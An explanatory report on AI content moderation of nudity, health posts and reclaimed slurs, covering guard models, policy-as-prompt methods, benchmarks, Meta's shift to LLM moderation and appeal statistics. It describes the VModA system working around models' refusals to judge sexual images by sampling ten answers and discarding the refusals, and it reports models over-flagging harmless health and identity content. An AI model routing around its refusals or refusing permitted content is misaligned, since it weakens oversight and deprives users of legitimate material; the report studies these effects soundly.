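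How much CLIP improved on NudeNet depends partly on whether a work can be both art and pornography. NudeNet flagged about 50 of the 143 censored works and CLIP about 22, a difference of about 28. If 10 of those 28 resembled Araki's photograph, someone who regards all art as safe would still count 28 fewer mistakes, while someone who thinks platforms should remove art that is also pornography would count 18 fewer mistakes and 10 more missed violations.

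The pornography labels have a similar weakness because they record where people posted an image. An erotic photograph from a Reddit forum counts as pornography, though a gallery might exhibit a similar one. Riccio and colleagues propose asking people to sort the same images, which would show how often humans agree. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how close 84.7% is to the best possible result.

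Whether a removal counts as over-flagging depends more on the platform's rules than on the philosophical dispute. Meta's current standard bans most photographs with visible female nipples, even if an artist took them. Two thirds of the censored works are photographs or look like photographs, so some of the removals may have been correct under the rules. The experiment measures how well classifiers separate art from pornography, not the share of allowed art that platforms remove.

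*PolicyShiftGuard* includes "high-art photography" in its definition of artistic context, unlike Meta's list of real-world art. But its requirement that a work be recognised still favours the painters in WikiArt over little-known living photographers.

A platform can avoid some of these judgements by asking whether nudity is sexual instead of whether it is art. Bluesky's "nudity" label works roughly this way. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), it covers fine-art photography and life drawing as well as naturism and casual selfies. An unknown photographer doesn't need recognition as an artist for their work to get this milder label. Deliberately erotic art benefits much less, because sorting by sexual content gives no basis for distinguishing it from pornography.

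## Language models that apply a written moderation policy

An image classifier learns a platform's policy from examples that people have labelled, so rare exceptions are hard to teach, as Meta found when it had too few breast-cancer posts to train on. In the policy-as-prompt approach, the platform gives a language model the written rules instead.

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) compare two moderation methods. In the older one, experts write guidelines, annotators label posts according to them, and a model learns from the labels. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old posts is often impractical. With policy-as-prompt, the platform edits the guidelines in the model's prompt, and the new rule can apply to the next post. The disadvantage is that one badly worded sentence in the prompt can affect every decision, whereas thousands of correct labels in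 a large dataset can outweigh a few bad ones.

### From policy to verdict

A moderation prompt usually contains rules, definitions, instructions for the answer and sometimes examples. The post follows, ideally with its caption as well as its image. A short invented policy might read:

1. Remove images that show an uncovered female nipple, including drawings.
2. Exception: keep the image, with a warning label, if the post gives health information and the image illustrates it.
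3. "Health information" means a symptom, a treatment, a personal experience of illness, or instructions such as how to examine yourself. A hashtag or the name of a disease is not enough.
4. The exception does not apply if the post advertises sexual content or services.
5. If it is unclear whether the image fits the caption, send the post to a reviewer.
6. Allowed example: a drawing of a breast self-examination with instructions. Prohibited example: a glamour photograph captioned "#breastcancer".
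7. State which rules apply, the evidence for each, and a verdict: keep, label, review or remove.

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a bare breast whose nipple has turned inward. The caption reads, "Mine started pulling in last spring, and it was cancer. If you notice this, see a doctor."

The nipple is visible, so rule 1 applies. The caption describes a symptom and a personal experience, and the photograph shows that symptom, so the post meets the exception in rule 2. It advertises nothing sexual, so rule 4 doesn't cancel the exception. The correct verdict is "label", with the caption and the inverted nipple as evidence.

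A search for "breast cancer" would have missed this post. A model that receives both the image and the caption can also check whether they match. If someone put the same caption under a glamour photograph, rule 5 should send the post to a reviewer. But a stolen medical photograph with a plausible caption could still pass.

The model's stated reasons help a reviewer check its verdict against the policy, but they are generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

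### Where the policy sits

A platform can prompt a general-purpose model in this way or use a guard model, a language model trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Guard models differ in how much of the policy the platform can change without retraining them.

| Where the policy sits | Examples | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in training | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | Which flags to act on, and what happens next |
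| Short definition in the prompt | ShieldGemma | The wording of the definition |
| Full policy in the prompt | gpt-oss-safeguard | Rules, definitions, exceptions, examples and answer format |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a category for sexual content. An operator could ignore that category or send flagged content to reviewers, but couldn't reliably add a health exception without training the model further.

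Google's ShieldGemma takes a short definition of a harm, and an operator could add "except for medical advice" to it. The addition might have little effect, because training also shapes what the model treats as harmful. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) groups ShieldGemma with the fixed models for this reason.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released as a research preview in October 2025, reasons through a full policy before it answers. It would suit the sample policy best, except that it processes only text. Another model would have to describe the photograph first. If that description left out the inverted nipple, gpt-oss-safeguard would not have the evidence for the exception.

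Even when a model accepts a custom policy, that policy may not override the built-in one. The official prompt for FlexGuard, another guard model, lists seven categories of unsafe content, including adult sexual content, and inserts the operator's policy under "additional rules". Content is unsafe if it falls into a built-in category or breaks an additional rule. An operator can therefore easily add prohibitions, but a health exception among the additional rules doesn't clearly override the built-in category.

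### Sensitivity to wording and format

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much the presentation of a policy matters. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and 2,115 playlist requests that moderators from a music platform had labelled. They reported results for six labels, including sexual content, hate and "not violating".

The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly the same. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest. Switching between plain text and data formats such as JSON also changed the results. Adding facts and examples to the policy improved average accuracy, although the effect varied by category.

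Two versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.90% and 78.97%). But they performed differently on individual categories and gave different answers to some requests. Palla and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity. Two prompts this accurate could disagree on up to 42% of requests if they never made a mistake on the same one. A platform choosing between two equally accurate nudity prompts could unknowingly pick the one that removes more health posts.

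This was a test of one older model on short texts, so newer models may be less sensitive, and the size of the effect on images is unknown. The recommended precautions still take little effort. They include testing each policy in several formats, keeping a library of difficult cases, and recording every change to the prompt with the reason for it. For nudity, the library could include mastectomy tattoos, self-examination drawings and pornographic photographs with false health captions. The platform would rerun these cases after every change to the prompt.

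Palla and colleagues also worry that platforms will write the rules that models can follow most easily. "Keep paintings and remove photographs" is easier to automate than "keep art", but it would remove art photography. This risk predates language models, since Meta's rules already favour paintings over photographs. A model that can process long instructions might reduce the pressure to simplify rules.

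### Following rules with exceptions

*SafePyramid*, a benchmark from researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tests whether models can apply policies supplied in the prompt. It consists of 1,000 invented conversations between users and a chatbot, in ten areas that include sexual content, privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- The simplest policy has independent rules, some of which the chatbot broke and some of which are only related to the topic.
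- The intermediate policy adds exceptions, which can cancel a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter.
- The hardest policy has the same types of rules but expresses them through an invented regulatory framework, so that models can't rely on familiar ideas about safety.

The model must list every rule that the chatbot broke. The scores below show the percentage of cases where the list was exactly right.

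| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 38.6% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
| Invented framework | 33.0 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 had the best average on a more lenient score that gives credit for lists that are nearly right. Exact matching is a harsh standard, because one mistake among 29 rules counts as complete failure. If a model judges each of n rules correctly with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability

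aⁿ

By this rough calculation, GPT-5.5 judged about 96% of rules correctly both with and without exceptions, so its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could be due only to having more rules to judge. The guard model's implied accuracy fell from about 94% to 87%, so the exceptions and conditions themselves seem to have made it less accurate.

The guard model did much better when given one rule at a time, with the relevant context. Its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. The guard model could apply many of the exceptions but was poor at finding and combining the right rules in a long policy. A platform could therefore ask the model separately whether an image shows prohibited nudity and whether the post meets the health exception, but checking 29 rules this way takes 29 requests.

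In the policies with exceptions, the exceptions were the largest source of error for most models. Models often found a phrase that resembled the condition for an exception and ignored evidence that the exception did not apply. For example, one exception covered users who asked exclusively about balancing religious freedom against child welfare. GPT-5.5 applied it to a user who asked about this but also requested detailed criteria for identifying child abuse in exorcisms. This type of mistake accounted for 43% of GPT-5.5's sampled failures on exception rules.

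The equivalent mistake in nudity moderation would be to accept a false health caption under a pornographic photograph. More reasoning helps somewhat. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high improved its lenient score by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on the invented frameworks.

These scores aren't error rates for nudity moderation. The benchmark contains no images, and it has no human baseline to show whether a trained reviewer would do better. Language models wrote and labelled the cases. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels but not all of them, so some apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. The scores also exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger models, so current systems may score higher.

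### An image system with a replaceable rule

VModA, the system that Bao and colleagues tested against Yahoo's classifier, applies a written rule to images. The operator inserts the rule and the type of image, such as "meme" or "school scene", into a fixed prompt. The system then works in stages:

1. It sharpens the image, identifies separate regions and extracts any text in the picture.
2. A vision-language model checks the text, the whole image and an enlarged view of each region against the rule.
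3. If it finds no violation, the model describes the objects, then their actions, then any symbolism or other implied meaning, and checks each description.
4. A language model makes a final check of the descriptions and the extracted text together.

Some models refuse to judge sexual images. To get around this, VModA requests ten answers to the same question and has a language model merge them, ignoring refusals. It repeats this for every region, so an image with five regions needs 60 answers in the second stage, besides the text check.

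The researchers ran VModA with four vision-language models on the same pornographic and neutral images as Yahoo's classifier. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| System | Recall, pornography | FPR, neutral images |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 96.9% | 6.8% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 98.6% | 10.8% |
| VModA with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| VModA with MiniCPM-V | 99.7% | 7.3% |
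| VModA with LLaVA | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| VModA with DeepSeek-VL | 97.0% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o, VModA wrongly flagged about half as many neutral images as Microsoft's tool and caught almost as much pornography. (The paper gives an accuracy of 98.5% for this version, but the reported precision and recall imply 96.7%.) With DeepSeek-VL, it wrongly flagged more than twice as many neutral images as Microsoft's tool, so the benefit depends heavily on the underlying model.

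The paper's largest reported gain was for school bullying, where VModA with GPT-4o flagged 95.0% of the images and the best commercial tool flagged 40.7%. All 300 test images broke the rule, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The result shows that VModA could adopt a new prohibition, but the test did not measure whether it could avoid flagging allowed images.

The pornography test did not cover exceptions either, because its rule was only "Ensure the image does not contain any pornographic materials". Adding an exception would require changing how VModA combines its checks. VModA currently flags an image if any check finds a violation, whereas an exception requires evidence from one check to cancel a flag from another. VModA would also need the user's caption, because it reads only the text inside the image. It could use the words "how to examine your breasts" if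 they appeared on a poster in the image, but not if they appeared in the caption.

### Meta's use of language models

In May 2025, Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), a US public radio station. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move to AI-first enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new systems are built on large language models.

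Before deployment, Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online; previous coverage was about 80 languages. This could help with posts like the Portuguese breast-cancer guide that Instagram removed in 2020, but Meta gave no results for health posts in any language.

In Meta's early tests, mistakes in enforcing the solicitation rule fell by more than 60%. Meta lists this result under the heading "Violating Adult Content", so it is easy to mistake for a result about nudity in general. The figure doesn't cover the nudity rule or measure how well the systems recognise medical, educational or artistic nudity. Fewer mistakes on solicitation could still help some users whose posts involve nudity, since Meta removed the bare-chested couple's posts under the solicitation rule.

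Broader figures came from a Financial Times report in June 2026, summarized by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. The newspaper reported that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

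These two figures don't establish that wrongful removals fell. If "errors" includes missed violations, the whole improvement could come from missing fewer of them. In this invented example, human reviewers catch 800 of 1,000 violations and the models catch 880, which is 10% more:

| | Human reviewers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 |
| Allowed posts wrongly removed | 200 | 228 |
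| Total errors | 400 | 348 |

Total errors fall by 13%, but wrongful removals rise by 14%. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as errors, its figure is better news for users. That figure is an average across policies, so it doesn't show the result for nudity or for any group of users.

Some Meta employees think the company is moving to AI moderation too fast. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless content and had too little oversight for such a rapid change. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), critics inside the company also considered its performance measures inadequate, which Meta disputed. Informants said the company was moving fast partly because automation could save billions of dollars that it needs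 for its AI investments. Meta rejected that explanation too. These are the views of a few unnamed employees, so they can't show how common the mistakes are, but they are a reason to ask for the underlying measurements.

The models' training could also limit how well they apply exceptions. According to heise, they learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those decisions may teach a model to correct common mistakes, but reviewers also wrongly rejected some appeals, including the bare-chested couple's. A model trained on such decisions could repeat the same errors even if its prompt contained a clear exception.

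Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Since small changes in wording can alter a single model's verdicts, a prompt tuned for Gemini may not work the same way with Muse Spark. Meta would need to repeat its tests on difficult nudity cases after the switch, even if the policy had not changed.

Wallace describes several wrongful restrictions in autumn 2026, including the suspension of the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition. Meta blamed its automated systems, but these cases are weak evidence about language models that apply nudity rules. Meta attributed the No Kings suspension first to unusual levels of activity and then to its network security systems, not to a judgement about a post's content.

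The Oversight Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed the March plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues argue that better models could reduce wrongful removals and explain decisions more clearly to users. They also warn about bias, invented facts and difficulty with humour and coded language. They want regular audits of how the models perform in actual use and urge Meta to publish its test results, including how performance varies between cultures.

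## Whether language models reduce unequal errors

A language model can make fewer mistakes overall than older software and still make most of them on the same groups' posts. Few researchers have compared these mistakes across groups, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for nudity exceptions. The closest tests cover ordinary photographs, questions about pregnancy, and slurs.

### Women and men in photographs

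In work presented at a Polish AI conference in April 2026, Zawadzka and Głomb compared classifiers that measure an image's similarity to NSFW concepts with vision-language models that follow instructions and return a decision with a written reason. They used photographs from GCC, the web collection on which Leu and colleagues had found that conventional classifiers flag women more often than men.

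Two models were stricter with images of men, and two others removed images of women more often. All of them judged the same collection, so the photographs alone can't explain why their biases ran in different directions. A platform that replaces one model with another, as Meta is doing with Gemini and Muse Spark, could therefore change which gender it over-flags without changing its policy.

The size of a gap matters more than its direction. A model that flagged 1.2% of men's pictures and 1.0% of women's would flag men's pictures slightly more often, but it would be far more equal than CLIP-classifier, the most unequal system that Leu and colleagues tested. Averaging across models can also mislead. If one model flags women 3 percentage points more often and another flags men 3 percentage points more often, the average gap is zero, but a platform that uses either model treats its users unequally.

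Models that reasoned before deciding did not consistently reduce the bias. Zawadzka and Głomb see transparency as the advantage of these models. For example, if a model removes a picture of a woman eating lunch and gives "suggestive pose" as the reason, a reviewer can spot the mistake, provided they read the reason.

### Questions about pregnancy

Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *RELIANCE*, tested three moderation models on reproductive health. In January 2025, they searched TikTok using 56 questions about pregnancy and the months around it, and collected the top six videos for each. They gave each model first a question with a video's transcript, then the whole exchange, including a chatbot's assessment of the video. They counted every flag as a false positive.

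| Model | Flagged question and transcript | Flagged chatbot's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 3.57% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 4.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0.5% |

Balloli and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the models, which follow different guidelines. The sample is also small, at 56 questions. A rate of 3.57% corresponds to two questions, so a couple of unlucky phrasings could account for all of OpenAI's flags in the first column. A rate of zero is no more certain, because a model that wrongly flagged 5% of such questions in general would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the 56.

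One of the flagged questions was "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?", which OpenAI's model classified as violence, apparently because of the word "kicking", despite its ordinary medical meaning here. A nudity exception would not have prevented this error, just as it would not have prevented Meta from removing the abortion posts under its drug rules.

When Llama Guard 3 flagged a response, it was usually for "specialized advice". Balloli and colleagues argue that applying this category consistently would have meant flagging most responses, because nearly all of them contained medical information. By that standard, a flag rate of 4.2% reflects inconsistency more than caution.

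The clinicians who annotated the videos found harmful information in a third of them, so some platforms might want to flag some of the transcripts, but that doesn't justify flagging the kicking question.

These results show that moderation models can over-flag women's health material, but not that they over-flag it more than other material, such as questions about men's health. The test also used only text, so it can't show how the models would treat nudity in a video of a birth.

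### An exception for reclaimed slurs

The closest test of adding an exception to a prompt concerns reclaimed language, in which members of a group express pride or belonging by using a slur that once targeted the group. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether language models can distinguish this use from a derogatory one.

Moderating slurs resembles moderating nudity because whether a word or an image of a bare breast is allowed can depend on who posts it and why. In both cases, a platform can write the exceptions into the prompt, and the model has to decide when they apply. Slurs may be harder to moderate, however, because a short post containing one may reveal nothing about its author, whereas a caption or diagram often shows why someone posted a nude image.

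The posts come from a dataset that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) built from Twitter and existing hate-speech collections for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. It has 100 posts each for the n-word, the homophobic f-word and the b-word. Twenty-one annotators from the Black, LGBTQ and women's communities judged whether each use was reclaimed, assuming that the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets.

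Chance and Chang compared the majority label for each post with the verdicts of four general-purpose models and four moderation models. They also included Perspective API, an older Google tool for scoring abusive text that is being retired. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. If a model labels half of the posts as reclaimed, a kappa of 0.30 means it agrees with the annotators on about 65% of posts, compared with 50% for guessing.

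Annotators had labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after receiving definitions. WildGuard went to the other extreme and flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. (Its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so this is not a test of its intended use.)

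The models agreed with the annotators most on the b-word and least on the n-word, for which nearly every model scored below zero. Chance and Chang argue that such failures fall disproportionately on Black users. But the annotators agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed, while their agreement for the b-word was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can't agree closely with labels that are close to random, so noisier labels could explain part of the difference between slurs.

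Evidence about Perspective API supports the concern more directly. Chance and colleagues asked the annotators whether they would want each post reported, first if the author belonged to the group and then if not. For the n-word, the tool's scores differed from the share of annotators who wanted a report by an average of 0.42 when the author was an insider and 0.14 when the author was an outsider. In effect, the tool scored every post as if an outsider had written it. A nudity classifier would make a similar mistake if it treated every bare breast as pornography by default.

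### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang tested the general-purpose models with a short prompt and a longer one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions improved results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not use definitions because their policies are fixed.

Unlike the short prompt, the longer prompt also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this assumption rather than from the definitions. The distinction matters for nudity moderation because explaining the health exception more clearly is a different remedy from telling the model that a cancer charity runs the account.

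With the longer prompt, the models' explanations used its vocabulary, including "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". Some of this wording appeared even when a model classified a post as derogatory. An explanation that repeats the policy's wording is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy well.

Chance and Chang also checked how many of the changed verdicts were right, using 50% as the rate expected at random. That rate is too low if most changes were to "reclaimed". Because 59% of the posts were reclaimed, a model that switched randomly chosen posts to that label would be right about 59% of the time.

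### When a looser rule looks like a better one

The result for ShieldGemma shows that a platform could easily misread an improvement. The model estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy, and the researchers counted a post as derogatory if that probability exceeded 0.5. They then revised the hate-speech policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation.

The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain that Chance and Chang highlight. F1 combines two measures:

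F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of "reclaimed" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of reclaimed posts that the model identifies. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.74. That is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score, even though the program would not distinguish reclaimed posts from others.

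The added sentence lowered the violation score of reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average, but it also lowered the score of derogatory posts by 0.06. If it had lowered every score by 0.13, the effect would have been identical to raising the threshold:

s − 0.13 > 0.50 is the same as s > 0.63

Posts that had scored between 0.50 and 0.63 would escape flagging, whether they were reclaimed or derogatory. This is loosening, which makes the system more lenient towards all posts. An exception needs discrimination in the statistical sense, which means separating allowed posts from prohibited ones.

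The drop for reclaimed posts was twice as large, but this doesn't necessarily show any discrimination, because the same evidence moves probabilities near 1 less than those near the middle. If a sentence multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.58, a score of 0.60 falls to about 0.46 and a score of 0.90 to about 0.84. These drops of 0.14 and 0.06 are close to ShieldGemma's averages, even though the sentence changed both posts' odds by the same factor.

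The exception's effect also varied by slur, which the averages don't show. For the n-word, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, so the exception barely distinguished them. For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). Most of the overall difference must therefore come from the f-word. If both kinds of post were spread evenly across the slurs, scores for reclaimed uses of the f-word fell by about 0.22, and scores for derogatory uses hardly fell at all. The same exception may have worked well for one community's language and poorly for another's.

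In a hypothetical example of this distinction for health posts, a platform tests two new versions of its policy on 100 allowed posts and 100 prohibited posts that have misleading health captions.

| | Original policy | Looser policy | More discriminating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed posts flagged | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Prohibited posts flagged | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| F1 for allowed posts | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

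Both new policies wrongly flag 20 fewer allowed posts and raise F1, but the looser one also lets through 20 more prohibited posts. A platform that reported only wrongful flags would not reveal this difference.

### Testing for the difference

Reporting flags on both allowed and prohibited posts, as in the table, shows how many more prohibited posts a looser policy misses. Evaluators can then compare the two policies at equal strictness by raising the threshold under the original policy until it also flags only 40 allowed posts. If it still catches 60 prohibited posts, the new wording did no better than a higher threshold would have.

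A measure called AUC makes this comparison across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prohibited post scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the posts, so the AUC stays the same.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services for detecting hate speech between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. On a collection of online comments, Perspective API wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless comments and Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5%. But Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful comments, while Amazon missed 8.1%. Their AUCs, which measure how well each service separates hateful from harmless comments, were almost equal, at 97.2% and 97.4%. Perspective therefore flagged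 fewer harmless comments mainly because it was more lenient.

Evaluators could also test nudity exceptions with matched pairs of posts, showing a model the same photograph once with a sincere account of breast cancer and once with an advertisement for sexual content that mentions the disease. A policy that distinguishes these contexts allows only the first post, whereas a looser one tends to allow both.

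They would need to repeat these checks for each group, because loosening the threshold can also narrow the error gap. If an over-flagged group has many allowed posts just above the threshold, even slightly loosening it for everyone will help that group most. The gap at equal recall is more informative because it shows whether the system treats groups more equally while catching the same share of prohibited material.

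A fixed set of test posts is a more reliable way to judge whether a model has improved than live removal counts. In a workshop that Pranav and colleagues describe, participants observed that creators learn to censor themselves because they expect removal. If queer artists stop posting nudes, wrongful removals of their work will fall even if the model has not improved.

### The same trade-off with images

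*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, reports a similar trade-off when models received both an image and text. Its dataset contains 8,187 image–text pairs, which people labelled safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline pairs refer to a harmful subject without harmful intent, often in an educational setting, and a chatbot should answer them.

The researchers told two models either to prioritise harmlessness or to be helpful, then measured how often they refused to answer.

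| Model and instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

Gemini refused far fewer borderline requests with the helpful instruction, but it also answered nearly half of the unsafe ones. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed how strict the models were but did not help them make the relevant distinctions.

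That conclusion is only partly right. The gap between Gemini's refusal rates for unsafe and borderline requests widened from 28 to 44 percentage points, so it may have separated them somewhat better as well as becoming more lenient, though two points on a curve aren't enough to be sure. Qwen got worse on all three types of request, refusing more safe and borderline ones and fewer unsafe ones, which a simple change in strictness can't explain.

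The table covers chatbot refusals rather than platform removals, and includes many subjects besides explicit content. It still gives a reason to distrust a simple instruction such as "be lenient with educational posts" until someone has tested it on prohibited posts.

Looser moderation may also harm the groups it is meant to help. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how often different groups wanted the same online comments removed. Women asked for removal more often than men. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. Lesbian, gay and bisexual participants were slightly more likely to ask for removal than others (0.33 against 0.31).

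These judgements were about hostile comments, so they don't show that the same people want stricter nudity rules. A woman could reasonably want a platform to remove harassment and keep her breast-cancer post, and loosening moderation in general would only help with keeping the post.

### Words that name a group

Hartmann and colleagues also examined how the five commercial services treat text about different groups. They replaced words for majority groups with words for marginalised ones, kept the rest of each sentence the same, and compared the hate-speech scores. This was a text version of the Guardian journalists' experiment with the bra.

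Sentences mentioning most marginalised groups scored higher than those mentioning the corresponding majority. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, while the difference for the broader LGBTQ label was only 0.05. If a service flags everything above 0.5, an increase of 0.24 would turn a harmless sentence that scored 0.30 into a false positive. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

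False positive rates could be very high. In one test of 400 phrases about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, or 92.5%. The collection included some phrases written by software, so the rate may not apply to ordinary posts.

Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of errors by hand and found that the services often flagged reclaimed slurs, neutral descriptions and replies that opposed hate speech. Reclaimed language made up 10% of the sampled false positives for OpenAI's service and 0% for Google's service and Perspective. These figures are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't show that Google's service and Perspective handled reclaimed language better.

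Moderation was most accurate for posts about women in these tests, whereas women fared worst in Leu and colleagues' tests of photographs. How a group fares can therefore vary with the type of content, and a fair text filter doesn't show that a platform's nudity filter is fair. The text tests also compare posts *about* groups. Anyone can write a sentence that mentions gay people, so the results are not error rates for gay users.

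*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) also found that guard models and the filters developers use to clean training data significantly over-flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. This happened even though organisations on different continents had built the systems around different definitions of harm. Giving a model a newer list of harms evidently doesn't remove the association between certain identities and danger.

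People would have kept 91.3% of the content that a guard model flagged in this audit, so the model's precision was 8.7%. Its false positive rate, the share of acceptable content that it flags, also depends on how much content deserves removal. If the model catches 90% of that content, the false positive rate would be about 9.5% when one item in 100 deserves removal and about 1% when one in 1,000 does.

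### Whether newer models do better

Most of these results come from old models. Hartmann and colleagues tested services as they were in 2024. *Policy Over Purpose* appeared in November 2026 but tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, which all date from 2024. *RELIANCE* used the same generation of moderation models. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to how accurately the systems platforms adopted in late 2026 would judge the same posts.

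Palaskar and colleagues included newer models in a separate test of classifying image–text pairs as safe or unsafe, with borderline pairs counted as safe. GPT-4o had an F1 of 54.1% and GPT-5 reached 74.6%, while human annotators averaged 91.0%. Newer models were therefore considerably better at judging images and text together, although the test included no models released after 2025.

Models still often misjudged acceptable image-text pairs when either the image or the text looked unsafe by itself, as with educational material about historical events. This matters for context exceptions because a medical caption likewise has to change the meaning of a photograph of a breast. In 34% of the errors on combined inputs, the model had judged the image and the text correctly when given each separately.

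Asking models to analyse the image, the text and their combination step by step raised GPT-4o's F1 on a three-way version of the task from 45.8% to 54.4%, but changed the results for Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 by about a point at most. This fits Zawadzka and Głomb's finding that reasoning does not reliably reduce bias, although Palaskar and colleagues measured overall accuracy rather than bias. The Apple benchmark does not break its results down by group, so GPT-5's higher score could come with a smaller, equal or larger error gap between women and men.

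## Appeals and outside review

Software or a reviewer can mistakenly remove a post that falls under a context exception, and the user must then appeal to get it back. An appeal can restore the post and sometimes stops the same mistake from affecting other people's posts. Appeals may also make moderation more equal, depending on who files them.

### The route to restoration

On Facebook and Instagram, the process runs as follows:

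1. Meta notifies the user that it has removed the post and names the rule.
2. The user appeals in the app.
3. A reviewer or software checks the post again, and Meta either restores it or upholds the removal.
4. If Meta upholds the removal, the user may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board. Users in the EU can also go to a certified dispute body or a court.

The third step is usually quick. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) gives a median of 0.9 hours for appeals by users whose content or accounts Meta had restricted, across all policies on both services. An appeal that succeeds that quickly could restore the content in time for most of an awareness campaign.

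The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, but the Board hears only a tiny fraction of the cases that users send it.

### Nudity appeals in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires large platforms to publish appeal figures. The table covers posts that Meta removed under its adult nudity rule in the EU between January and June 2025. The Facebook figures come from a companion report by Meta (2025).

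| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity removals | 1,702,347 | 2,884,181 |
| Share removed by software | 92% | 94% |
| Appeals | 364,143 | 396,344 |
| Posts restored after appeal | 215,448 | 218,366 |
| Restorations ÷ appeals | 59% | 55% |
| Restorations ÷ removals | 13% | 8% |

(The percentages are approximate, because some appeals and restorations concern earlier removals.)

More than half of these appeals succeeded, compared with 16% of hateful-conduct appeals on Instagram and 12% on Facebook. The European Commission counts 165 million appealed decisions across all platforms and policies since the law took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

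Nudity made up 12% of Instagram's removals but 39% of the posts it restored after an appeal. This suggests nudity removals are mistaken unusually often, though nearly half of all removals were for spam, which users rarely appealed.

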